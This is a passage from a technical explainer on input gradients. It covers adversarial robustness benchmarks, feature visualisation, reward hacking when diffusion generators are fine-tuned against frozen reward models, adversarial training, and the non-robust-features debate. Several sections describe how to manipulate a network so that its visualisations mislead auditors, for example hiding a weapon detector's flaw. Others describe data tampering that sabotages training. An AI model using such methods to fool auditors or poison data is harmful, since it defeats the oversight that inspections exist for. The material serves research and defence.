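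An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and another succeeds on images 21 to 60, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%. Croce and Hein also found networks on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The ranking accepts only defences that generally have non-zero input gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop for each input, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each defence.

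In late 2020, RobustBench listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0.00% under attack at ε = 8/255. Four published defences scored 1.35% or less under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04%, slightly below the 46% they had reported with PGD, so PGD had been a fairly good test of that network. The top-ranked network at the time scored 65.87%.

By April 2026 the top accuracy under attack on RobustBench had risen to 73.71%, reached by a very large residual network whose training included 300 million synthetic images. The network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so attacks within the limit still changed its answer from right to wrong on about a fifth of all test images. On CIFAR-100, the top model on RobustBench had an accuracy of 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

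Second place on both lists went to MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already robust network that removes small variations in its internal values. Its scores show why AutoAttack isn't enough by itself:

| MeanSparse | AutoAttack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The adapted attack replaces the added operation with a smoother approximation when it computes the gradient, much as an attacker could leave out the rounding in the small network. MeanSparse would have ranked first on both lists if it had been tested only with AutoAttack.

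*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks RobustBench's entries by their AutoAttack scores. Another MeanSparse network leads on ImageNet, with 62.12% at the smaller limit of 4/255 and 78.80% on unaltered images. The 62.12% may be slightly too high, given what happened on the other two datasets. Bunzel also reports that none of the 186 robust networks he compared matches the best ordinary network on unaltered images. The newest of the 186 dates from 2024, so the top of the ranking may lag behind current research.

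Small differences between papers' scores can come from the test procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its scores are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's for the same networks.

A high score also applies only to the kind of change tested. In an example from RobustBench's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly under the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. According to the instructions, adversarial training still helps on average across the full set of corruptions, which also includes blur and noise.

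## Optimising inputs, and training networks that produce them

An adversarial attack starts from a real input and may change it only slightly. Without that limit, the same procedure can build an input from scratch. It starts from random noise and, with the network's weights fixed, uses the gradient to adjust the input to maximise or minimise a chosen quantity. If a second network produces the input, the same gradient can be used to train that second network's weights.

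### Four ways to optimise an input

Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the quantity to maximise as

a(x) − R(x),

where a(x) is the unit's output and R(x) is a penalty on inputs that look unnatural. Each step of the search is

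xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η₁∇ₓa − η₂∇ₓR,

with step sizes η₁ and η₂. This is like ordinary training, but with the weights fixed and the input changing.

Feature visualisation uses activation maximisation to produce images that people study to learn what a unit detects. Several later studies tested the version of the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which applies it to single units, channels (one filter's outputs at every position in the image), whole layers and a classifier's logits. Maximising logits gave better images than maximising class probabilities, possibly because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the other logits, which doesn't require anything in the image to look like the class.

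Inversion tests how much a layer's values reveal about the image that produced them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, record the layer's values Φ₀ for an image and then search for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ(x) is the layer's output for x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many inputs may fit equally well. In the small network, (1, 2) gives the hidden values (0, 2), but so does (0, 4). A slight penalty on large inputs would favour neither, because (4/3, 4/3) gives the same hidden values and is shorter than both.

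Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed five different images from the 1,000 numbers in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier before the softmax, and all five were practically equivalent as inputs to the classifier. Several other layers retained almost photographic detail. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to do the inversion instead, and recovered colours and rough outlines even from the class probabilities. But a trained inverter also learns what images usually look like, so some of the detail in its pictures may come from its training rather than from the representation it inverts.

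For a language model, the optimised input can be a short list of artificial embeddings placed in front of the text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, minimise

L = −log p(Y | P, X),

where X is the embedded text, Y is the correct answer and P contains the artificial embeddings. Each update is P ← P − η∇_P L, averaged over a batch of examples, and the model's own weights never change. For a version of the language model T5 with 11 billion weights, five such vectors hold only 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, prompts of 100 vectors did about as well with this model as retraining all of its weights, but with smaller models they did worse. Lester and colleagues mostly couldn't interpret the learned vectors, except that vectors initialised with the names of the classes tended to stay close to those words.

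All examples of a task share the same prompt vectors, so the vectors carry information from one example to the next, as weights do. The forum's objection that inputs are data, which nobody can modify, therefore doesn't apply to prompt vectors.

### Activation maximisation on the small network

The small network's output has no maximum, since doubling the input doubles the output. Subtracting half the squared length of the input gives an objective that does have one:

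f(x) − ½(x₁² + x₂²).

The objective's gradient is ∇f − x. At (1, 2) this is (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1), so the search raises the first coordinate and lowers the second. With a step size of 0.4, the input moves to (1.4, 1.6) and then to (1.64, 1.36). The first coordinate now exceeds the second, so the first hidden unit, which was inactive at (1, 2), becomes active. This changes ∇f to (3, 0). The next step moves the input to about (2.18, 0.82), and the search converges on (3, 0). There the output is 9, up from 4 at (1, 2), and the objective is 4.5, up from 1.5.

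The optimised input (3, 0) misrepresents how the network treats (1, 2). At (1, 2), raising the second coordinate raises the output at a rate of 1, through the second hidden unit. The same effect is present at (3, 0), but an equal and opposite effect through the first hidden unit cancels it. The second coordinate of (3, 0) and its entry in the score gradient are therefore both 0, which wrongly suggests that the network ignores that coordinate. The first hidden unit also contributes a third of the output of 9 at (3, 0), but nothing at (1, 2).

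In general, this search stops only where ∇f − x = 0, so the optimised input equals the score gradient at that point. It needn't resemble the score gradient at any real input. The result also depends on where the search starts. At (−1, 1) both hidden units are off, so a search from there shrinks the input to (0, 0) and never reaches (3, 0).

### Noise and priors

Searching for an image without a penalty usually produces something like television static. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that a classifier labels "bell pepper". As with adversarial examples, many small pixel changes add up, and the objective doesn't reward similarity between neighbouring pixels. The classifier also never saw static during training, so nothing in training discouraged a strong response to it. *Feature Visualization* adds that pooling and strided convolutions (filters that skip positions) leave checkerboard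 patterns in the gradient, although it doesn't claim that this fully explains the noise.

Researchers therefore add a prior, which is any penalty or restriction that favours natural-looking images. A common one is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If the small network's two inputs are neighbouring pixels, subtracting a further ½(x₁ − x₂)² from the objective moves the optimum from (3, 0) to (2, 1). The network hasn't changed, so this shift isn't evidence of what it has learned. In practice, smoothing also removes real edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a version of total variation strong enough to remove bright spikes from their reconstructions also washed out the image.

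Other priors change the search itself. Randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after small movements. *Feature Visualization* also optimises the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and scales them so that fine detail doesn't dominate. These methods make the textures clearer, but an image optimised for "bell pepper" may still contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper.

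A stronger prior uses a generator network G, which turns a short list of numbers h, the code, into a realistic image. The search then changes the code instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ₕa = J_Gᵀ∇ₓa,

where J_G is the generator's Jacobian. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced this approach and obtained much more realistic pictures, though its generator worked less well with some classifier architectures than others. With such a strong prior, it is hard to know which details come from the classifier and which from the generator. Even simpler priors may add outside bias, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes.

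Instead of maximising the unit's activation, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, choose real images that activate the unit and optimise a new image until the values in each channel of earlier layers are distributed similarly to those of the real images. This discourages repeated patterns, because a channel full of high values would no longer match. They report that people found the pictures easier to understand. However, an image built to match a set of real images is unlikely to reveal that the unit also responds to something missing from that set.

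A high activation doesn't guarantee a clear picture, either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a network that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the run with the highest activation didn't produce the clearest face. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye from several runs. Choosing by eye is reasonable for illustrations but risky for evidence, because someone who expects a face will tend to choose a picture that has one.

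### Whether the pictures help people

The argument for optimising an image instead of searching a dataset is that it can separate the features that cause a unit to respond from those that merely appear alongside them. A unit that responds strongly to photographs of dogs may be responding to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. An optimised image might contain only the features that cause the response.

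*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised pictures help people predict what a channel responds to. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the references were optimised pictures and 92% when they were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. This first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave similar results, with no significant difference between experts and lay people.

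Both kinds of reference might help with that task even if neither shows which part of a photograph matters. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part. They asked more than 300 online participants which copy activated the unit more. Accuracy was 60% without any references, 68% with optimised pictures, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other alternatives. The optimised pictures gave some help, but had no clear advantage over the other references, even in a task where they should have had one.

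*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that photographs were also more helpful than optimised pictures for every other model it tested. These models included an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose optimised pictures helped people substantially more than an ordinary ResNet-50's did. This fits the earlier finding that robust networks have more image-like gradients.

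Photographs may have had an unfair advantage in these tests, because the images participants judged were also photographs. Optimised pictures could still reveal responses to inputs that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Manipulated visualisations

Someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to a classifier. One unit of the circuit detects whether the input is a natural image or comes from a visualisation search, which is easy because the search starts from noise. The circuit passes on the original unit's response if the image is natural, and an unrelated unit's response otherwise. The visualisation of a unit that responds to feathers in photographs can then show a donut. Manipulating the whole last layer of an ImageNet classifier in this way reduced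 its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Units added to a ResNet-50 made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy. The added units are inactive on natural images but respond to the much stronger activations that optimisation produces. Similarly, the first hidden unit of the small network is inactive at (1, 2) but helps determine where the search ends.

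Changes to the architecture are fairly easy to detect. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) changed only the weights. They fine-tuned the network so that, for inputs between the usual starting noise and a chosen picture, a unit's input gradient points towards that picture. A second loss term penalises changes in the network's responses to real images. When they made the visualisation of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The visualisation had the dog's eyes and fur pattern but not the composition of the target photograph.

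Bareeva and colleagues also built a weapon detector that wrongly labels assault rifles as harmless. A variant of the method that fits activations instead of gradients made the visualisation of its "assault rifle" feature show a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. An auditor who relied on the picture would probably miss the problem. Looking at the real images that activate the feature most would expose it, since 91 of the top 100 would be the same before and after the manipulation. (Bareeva and colleagues give this overlap as a ratio of 0.84 between the shared images and all the images in either list.)

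Ordinary networks have a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmanipulated classifier processes visualisations of a class and photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the processing differed about as much as it does between photographs of different classes, and it became more similar only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore activate the right output through quite different units from those that photographs activate.

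Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function is largest and smallest, and its values there, generally isn't enough to predict it elsewhere, even if you know the function is a neural network. For example, with the same penalty on large inputs, the function 3x₁ has the same optimum as the small network, (3, 0), and the same output there, 9. But at (1, 2) its output is 3, while the network's is 4, and its gradient is (3, 0), while the network's is (2, 1). Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

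### Training one network through another

With the generator prior, a gradient passes from one network back into the generator, and the search uses it to change the generator's input code while keeping its weights fixed. Using the gradient to change the weights instead can train the generator.

Suppose an upstream network with weights θ produces x, and a downstream network turns x into a score s. The chain rule gives

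∇_θ s = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ∇ₓs.

The upstream network's weights come before the downstream network's first layer, so the downstream network's input gradient now provides their training signal. For example, let the upstream network have one weight w and output (w, 2w), with w = 1. The small network's score gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 1), so its output changes with w at a rate of 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Raising w to 1.01 raises that output from 4 to 4.04.

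In a generative adversarial network, the upstream network is a generator that turns random numbers z into an image G(z). The downstream network is a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. If D is its logit for "real" and σ(D) is the corresponding probability, the generator's usual loss is −log σ(D(G(z))). Its gradient is

−(1 − σ(D)) · (∂G/∂θ)ᵀ∇ₓD.

Another loss, log(1 − σ(D)), has the same gradient except that σ(D) replaces 1 − σ(D). When the discriminator gives a generated image only a 0.001 probability of being real, this factor is 0.999 with the usual loss and 0.001 with the other. The usual loss therefore gives a much larger gradient when the generator is doing badly. Training the generator also depends on the score gradient ∇ₓD being useful, which is one reason to penalise its size when training the discriminator.

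In reinforcement learning, a policy network π chooses an action for each state, and a value network Q estimates how much reward will follow. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as the force of a motor, the policy can improve by following

(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = π(s)

and averaged over states. Only the action's part of the input gradient appears, because the policy network doesn't set the state it receives. If the small network is the value network, with the state as its first input and the action as its second, the derivative with respect to the action at (1, 2) is 1. The policy should therefore raise the action.

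An embedding table is a simpler case. The table has one row of weights for each token, and the language model receives the row itself as its input. The derivative of the input with respect to the row is therefore the identity matrix, and the weight gradient for token i is

∂L/∂Eᵢ = the sum of ∇ₓL over all positions where token i occurs.

Rows for tokens that don't occur in the batch get a gradient of zero. In the first section, (1, 2) was a measurement. If it were instead a token's row feeding into the small network, the step to (0.98, 1.99) would be useful, because the row is a weight that the model will use whenever the token appears again.

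### Exploiting the downstream network

An upstream network can raise its score by producing better outputs, or by producing outputs that the downstream network overrates. The input gradient doesn't distinguish between the two. In the reinforcement learning example with a state of 1, the value network's estimate for any action above 1 is 2 + a, which rises without limit. Suppose the actual reward is 4 − (a − 2)², so that the estimate is exactly right at the current action of 2. If each update raises the action by 1, two updates give:

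| Action | Estimated reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |

Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness, but here training builds it into the upstream network's weights, so it can affect every output.

New data can correct the error. If the agent tries the action 4 and receives no reward, the value network can learn from that. A discriminator also keeps training on the generator's latest images. The problem is smaller for embedding tables, because their loss compares the model's predictions with real text and the whole model trains together on that loss. The risk is greatest when the downstream network is frozen and nobody checks its scores.

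Fine-tuning an image generator often involves a frozen network of this kind, a reward model that is trained on people's judgements of images and scores each generated image. The generator is typically a diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise. Some methods maximise the score r directly by sending ∇ₓr back through the noise-removal steps to the generator's weights. The formula is the same as before, with the reward model as the downstream network.

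*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. According to *GARDO* (2025), typical signs are extreme colour saturation and visual noise, which are also common in activation maximisation without a prior.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) measured the problem while fine-tuning a generator through the gradient of HPS v2.1, a widely used model of human preferences. The HPS v2.1 score rose, but other reward models' scores and the visual quality of the images fell. The paper's remedy is to take the gradient from a flattened version of the reward model, whose score changes less sharply with small changes to the image or to the model's own weights. This doesn't require retraining the reward model, and it improved all the scores. The scores only approximate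 human judgement, however, so a blind comparison by people would be stronger evidence.

It isn't clear how much the gradient contributes to reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to the reward gradient are more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning, which can work from the scores alone. But the paper's own reinforcement learning experiments still produced high-scoring images full of visible flaws, with many different rewards. A generator can evidently learn to exploit a reward model's errors without the gradient, though the gradient may speed this up.

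A common safeguard is to penalise the fine-tuned generator for moving too far from the original one. Like the image prior in activation maximisation, this penalty keeps the search near images on which the downstream network is more likely to be accurate. It also has a similar drawback. *GARDO* reports that the penalty prevents the worst failures but often slows training and stops the generator from exploring new kinds of images. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards during the intermediate noise-removal steps. It reports less reward hacking with this method but still describes the general problem as unresolved.

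## Training on inputs altered by their own gradients

An input's gradient can be used to alter the example before the network trains on it, which indirectly changes the network's weights. This is possible even when the input is a measurement and there is no upstream network to train.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the most damaging change within the limit ε:

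min_θ E[ max_Δ L(θ; x + Δ, y) ], with every |Δⱼ| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the training examples. For a large network, software can't find the inner maximum exactly, so it uses an attack to approximate it. Each update goes:

1. Take a batch of training examples and hold the weights fixed.
2. Alter each input by following its loss gradient uphill, in one step or several.
3. Compute the weight gradient on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
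4. Update the weights and discard the altered inputs.

The next update needs new adversarial examples, because the old ones exploited weights that have since changed.

In the small network, the earlier sign step with ε = 0.1 changed the input to (1.1, 2.1) and raised the error from 1 to 1.3, so the error signal increases from 2 to 2.6. Multiplying 2.6 by the altered input gives a weight gradient of (2.86, 5.46) for the active row, compared with (2, 4) on the original input. The new gradient is 38% longer but points in almost the same direction, so this first update is much like an ordinary one with a higher learning rate.

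The two kinds of training diverge once the network fits the example. With an output weight of 2, the active row could be (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 0.75), and the network would output exactly 3 either way. The ordinary loss is zero in both cases, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer one to the other. But the score gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1.5), so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can move the output by 0.2 in the first case and by only 0.15 in the second. The worst-case losses are 0.02 and 0.01125, and adversarial training favours the second row. (Penalising the size of the gradient gives a similar preference without an attack.)

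Step 3 treats the altered input as a constant, although it depends on the weights. If the attack finds the exact maximum, and only one input attains it, this still gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss. With a sign step, a tiny change in the weights normally leaves every sign the same, so Goodfellow and colleagues point out that training can't account for how the attack will change when the weights do. Adding a multiple of the gradient itself would make this possible, but they found that it improved the network much less, perhaps because such examples are easier to resist.

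*Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (Nøkland, 2015) used a one-step attack, which adds one forward and one backward pass to each update. With a ten-step attack, an update takes about 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or a little under eight times as much if the software skips the weight gradients during the attack.

Random changes take less computation but don't have the same effect. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. When they trained it on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, it misclassified 86.2%, and with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, it misclassified 90.4%. To first order, random changes raise the loss as often as they lower it. In the small network, the four possible changes of ±0.1 per coordinate alter the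 output by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, which average to zero.

Adversarial training can also overfit, so that a network resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) found that five common techniques narrowed this gap, including weight decay, a large initial learning rate and stopping training early.

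### Updating the training data itself

Adversarial training discards its altered inputs after one update. Mosca and Magoulas (2016), in *Learning input features representations in deep learning*, proposed keeping them. Their method carries backpropagation one step past the first layer and uses the leftover gradient, the course's dA0, to change the training data. They reported that this made training converge faster. Mosca and Magoulas (2018), in *Hardening against adversarial examples with the Smooth Gradient Method*, then tested whether it also makes networks more robust. The rule is

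xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + λ∇ₓL(xₜ),

where t counts epochs and λ is a learning rate for the inputs, which they set to 0.2.

The changes accumulate across epochs, and the rule sets no limit on how far an input can move. The rule uses the gradient itself instead of its signs, so an example that the network already fits well hardly moves, whereas a sign step would still move it by the full ε.

With λ = 0.2, the small network's input moves from (1, 2) to (1.4, 2.2), where the output is 5 and the loss is 2, so the example has become harder. With λ = −0.2, the input moves to (0.6, 1.8), where the output matches the target of 3. The loss and the weight gradient are then zero, so the network learns nothing from the altered example, even though it still outputs 4 for the original.

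Mosca and Magoulas nevertheless say that values of λ from −1 to 1 work well. If negative values help, harder examples can't fully explain the benefit. Some of it might come simply from varying the inputs, which they could have tested by making random changes of the same size.

The idea of altering inputs using their own gradients has been traced to a 1991 language system that adjusted its word representations by backpropagating to the input. The system kept using the adjusted representations, so they worked like weights. An altered training image, by contrast, has no use after training, when the network receives new, unaltered images.

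The 2018 experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without data augmentation, and Mosca and Magoulas took the median of five runs. These are the results for convolutional networks, with a fast gradient sign attack of size 0.1:

| Dataset | No attack: ordinary | No attack: updated inputs | Attack: ordinary | Attack: updated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48% | 99.49% | 84.16% | 89.01% |
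| MNIST, augmented | 99.55% | 99.64% | 91.47% | 92.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.51% | 90.48% | 51.20% | 66.86% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 93.06% | 93.11% | 74.24% | 74.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.87% | 65.84% | 26.19% | 40.92% |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 70.02% | 70.45% | 48.47% | 48.29% |

Without an attack, the differences aren't statistically significant. (Mosca and Magoulas say that λ = 1 gave a significant improvement in their earlier work, but they chose 0.2 for robustness.) Under attack, the updates helped a lot on unaugmented CIFAR images, but not at all on augmented ones. Augmentation alone did better than the updates alone, at 74.24% against 66.86% on CIFAR-10. Since most people who train image classifiers already use augmentation, these results give them little reason to add the updates.

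Even the gains on unaugmented images are uncertain, because the only test was a single-step attack. The same improvement could have come from gradient masking, which a multi-step attack could have revealed. Mosca and Magoulas also preprocessed the CIFAR images to remove correlations between pixels, so an attack of size 0.1 isn't comparable with the usual limit of 8/255.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

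In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the labels as well as the images to test whether adversarial changes contain anything useful for classifying ordinary images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst small change to each input. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust. For example, a faint texture might predict the class well until an attacker replaces it with the texture of another class.

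The experiment goes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image.
3. Follow the classifier's input gradient to lower its loss for class t, keeping the change small.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the change to each image could have a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that is about 2.3 per value on the usual 0–255 scale. A person would still see the original object and think the label was wrong.

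Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one dataset, each target was random, so the label was unrelated to the visible object. In the other, the target depended on the true class, so every dog, for instance, got the same wrong label. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

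| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more surprising. A network that learned to recognise the visible objects would give every test image the wrong label and score 0%, while guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the small changes, despite the more obvious but misleading evidence in the rest of the image.

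Those changes came from input gradients. If the gradients had pointed only towards quirks of the first classifier, the new network would have learned only those quirks, which don't help classify unaltered images. The result therefore suggests that the gradients also pointed towards patterns that distinguish the classes.

Different architectures are likely to learn some of the same patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues made a fixed-target dataset with a ResNet-50 and used it to train five architectures. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy with this dataset were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they were instead trained the ordinary way.

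In a separate experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They started from a randomly chosen image and optimised it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for it as for a target image. They then gave it the target image's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate on unaltered images but had almost no robustness.

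### Leakage from the original classifier

Several researchers published replies with their own experiments. Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new network was recovering what the first classifier had learned, a form of distillation. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on these unaltered but wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% test accuracy.

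He also used an MNIST classifier to label Fashion-MNIST pictures as digits, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these mislabelled pictures classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. The wrong labels evidently contained a lot of information about the classifier that produced them.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they too had hypothesized that features were being distilled from one network to another. Distillation could produce an accurate network only if the features were useful on ordinary images.

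This seems right, although Wallace's objection limits what the experiment proves. His labels were a classifier's predictions, while Ilyas and colleagues' labels were either random or a fixed function of the true class, so in their experiment the classifier's knowledge could only pass through the changes to the images. Input gradients can evidently transmit what a network has learned. But the first classifier learned from correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show that its gradients contain anything it hadn't learned from them.

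Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the changes also contained faint traces of robust features. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. With the random-target data it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above the 10% expected from guessing. With the fixed-target data it reached only 6.81%. Robust features could therefore explain part of the 63.3% result, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7%. (He compares 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result, not the CIFAR-10 one.)

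In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Each step of his attack moves an image towards the target class according to one network, and towards its true class according to ten others. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, with the next class in the list always used as the target.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
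|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's agreement with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's examples mostly learned to recognise the visible object and give it the next class's label. His attack may have encouraged this by strengthening the features of the true class as well as avoiding those of the target. Still, the experiment shows that an attack can fool one network almost perfectly without using patterns that other networks share. An input gradient can therefore contain both general information about the classes and patterns specific to one network.

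Nakkiran also showed that such accidents can arise from overfitting. He generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of only 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network.

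Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can arise this way, and said they had never meant to claim that all of them come from useful features. They claimed that fixing overfitting and similar faults wouldn't be enough, because networks would still rely on useful but fragile patterns.

The relabelling experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. If someone subtly moves every image towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place, a network trained on these images will often misclassify unaltered ones. Nakkiran calculates from the experiment's result that this would happen for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proposes adversarial training as a defence against this kind of tampering.

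### How the gradient acquires this information

Part of the explanation follows from the two products in the backward pass. Each ordinary update subtracts a multiple of δxᵀ from the first-layer weights, so it changes each row by a multiple of the training input. In the small network, the earlier training step changed the second row to

(0.98, 0.46) = (1, 0.5) − 0.02·(1, 2).

After many such updates, each row of W₁ is its starting value plus a weighted sum of training inputs. The input gradient, W₁ᵀδ, is a combination of these rows, so it is also a weighted sum of training inputs, plus a contribution from the starting weights. Moving an image along this gradient adds a faint mixture of the training data, with weights that depend on what the network learned about each class. This derivation applies to plain gradient descent with a fully connected first layer. In a convolutional layer, image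 patches replace whole images.

The algebra doesn't guarantee that a new network can learn from the mixture. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that, for a simple two-class problem with normally distributed data, training on data altered by an arbitrarily strong attacker can give perfect accuracy on unaltered data, even when almost every label is effectively wrong. But the paper warns that this doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10, so results from such simple problems may have little bearing on photographs.

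*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) uses a more image-like model of the data. Each input has many patches. A few contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many others contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a texture. Li and Li prove that a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU mainly learns the weak features under ordinary training, because their combined effect over many patches is larger than that of the strong features.

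Li and Li's version of adversarial training alters each input by one gradient step on the correct class's score before each weight update. The attack is limited to about the size of the weak features, so it can cancel them or replace them with another class's features, but it can hardly affect the strong (robust) ones. They prove that this training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the robust ones, and experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support the prediction. The proof depends on an assumed mix of patches, so these experiments are important evidence that this model of the data is realistic.

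### The effect on ordinary accuracy

A network that stops using fragile patterns will probably make more mistakes on unaltered images if those patterns help to classify them. Suppose two classes are equally common, and each input has two independent, normally distributed coordinates. The first has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it predicts the class better than the first. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.2 can move the second coordinate's mean to the wrong side of zero.

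| Linear classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of both coordinates | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| First coordinate only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

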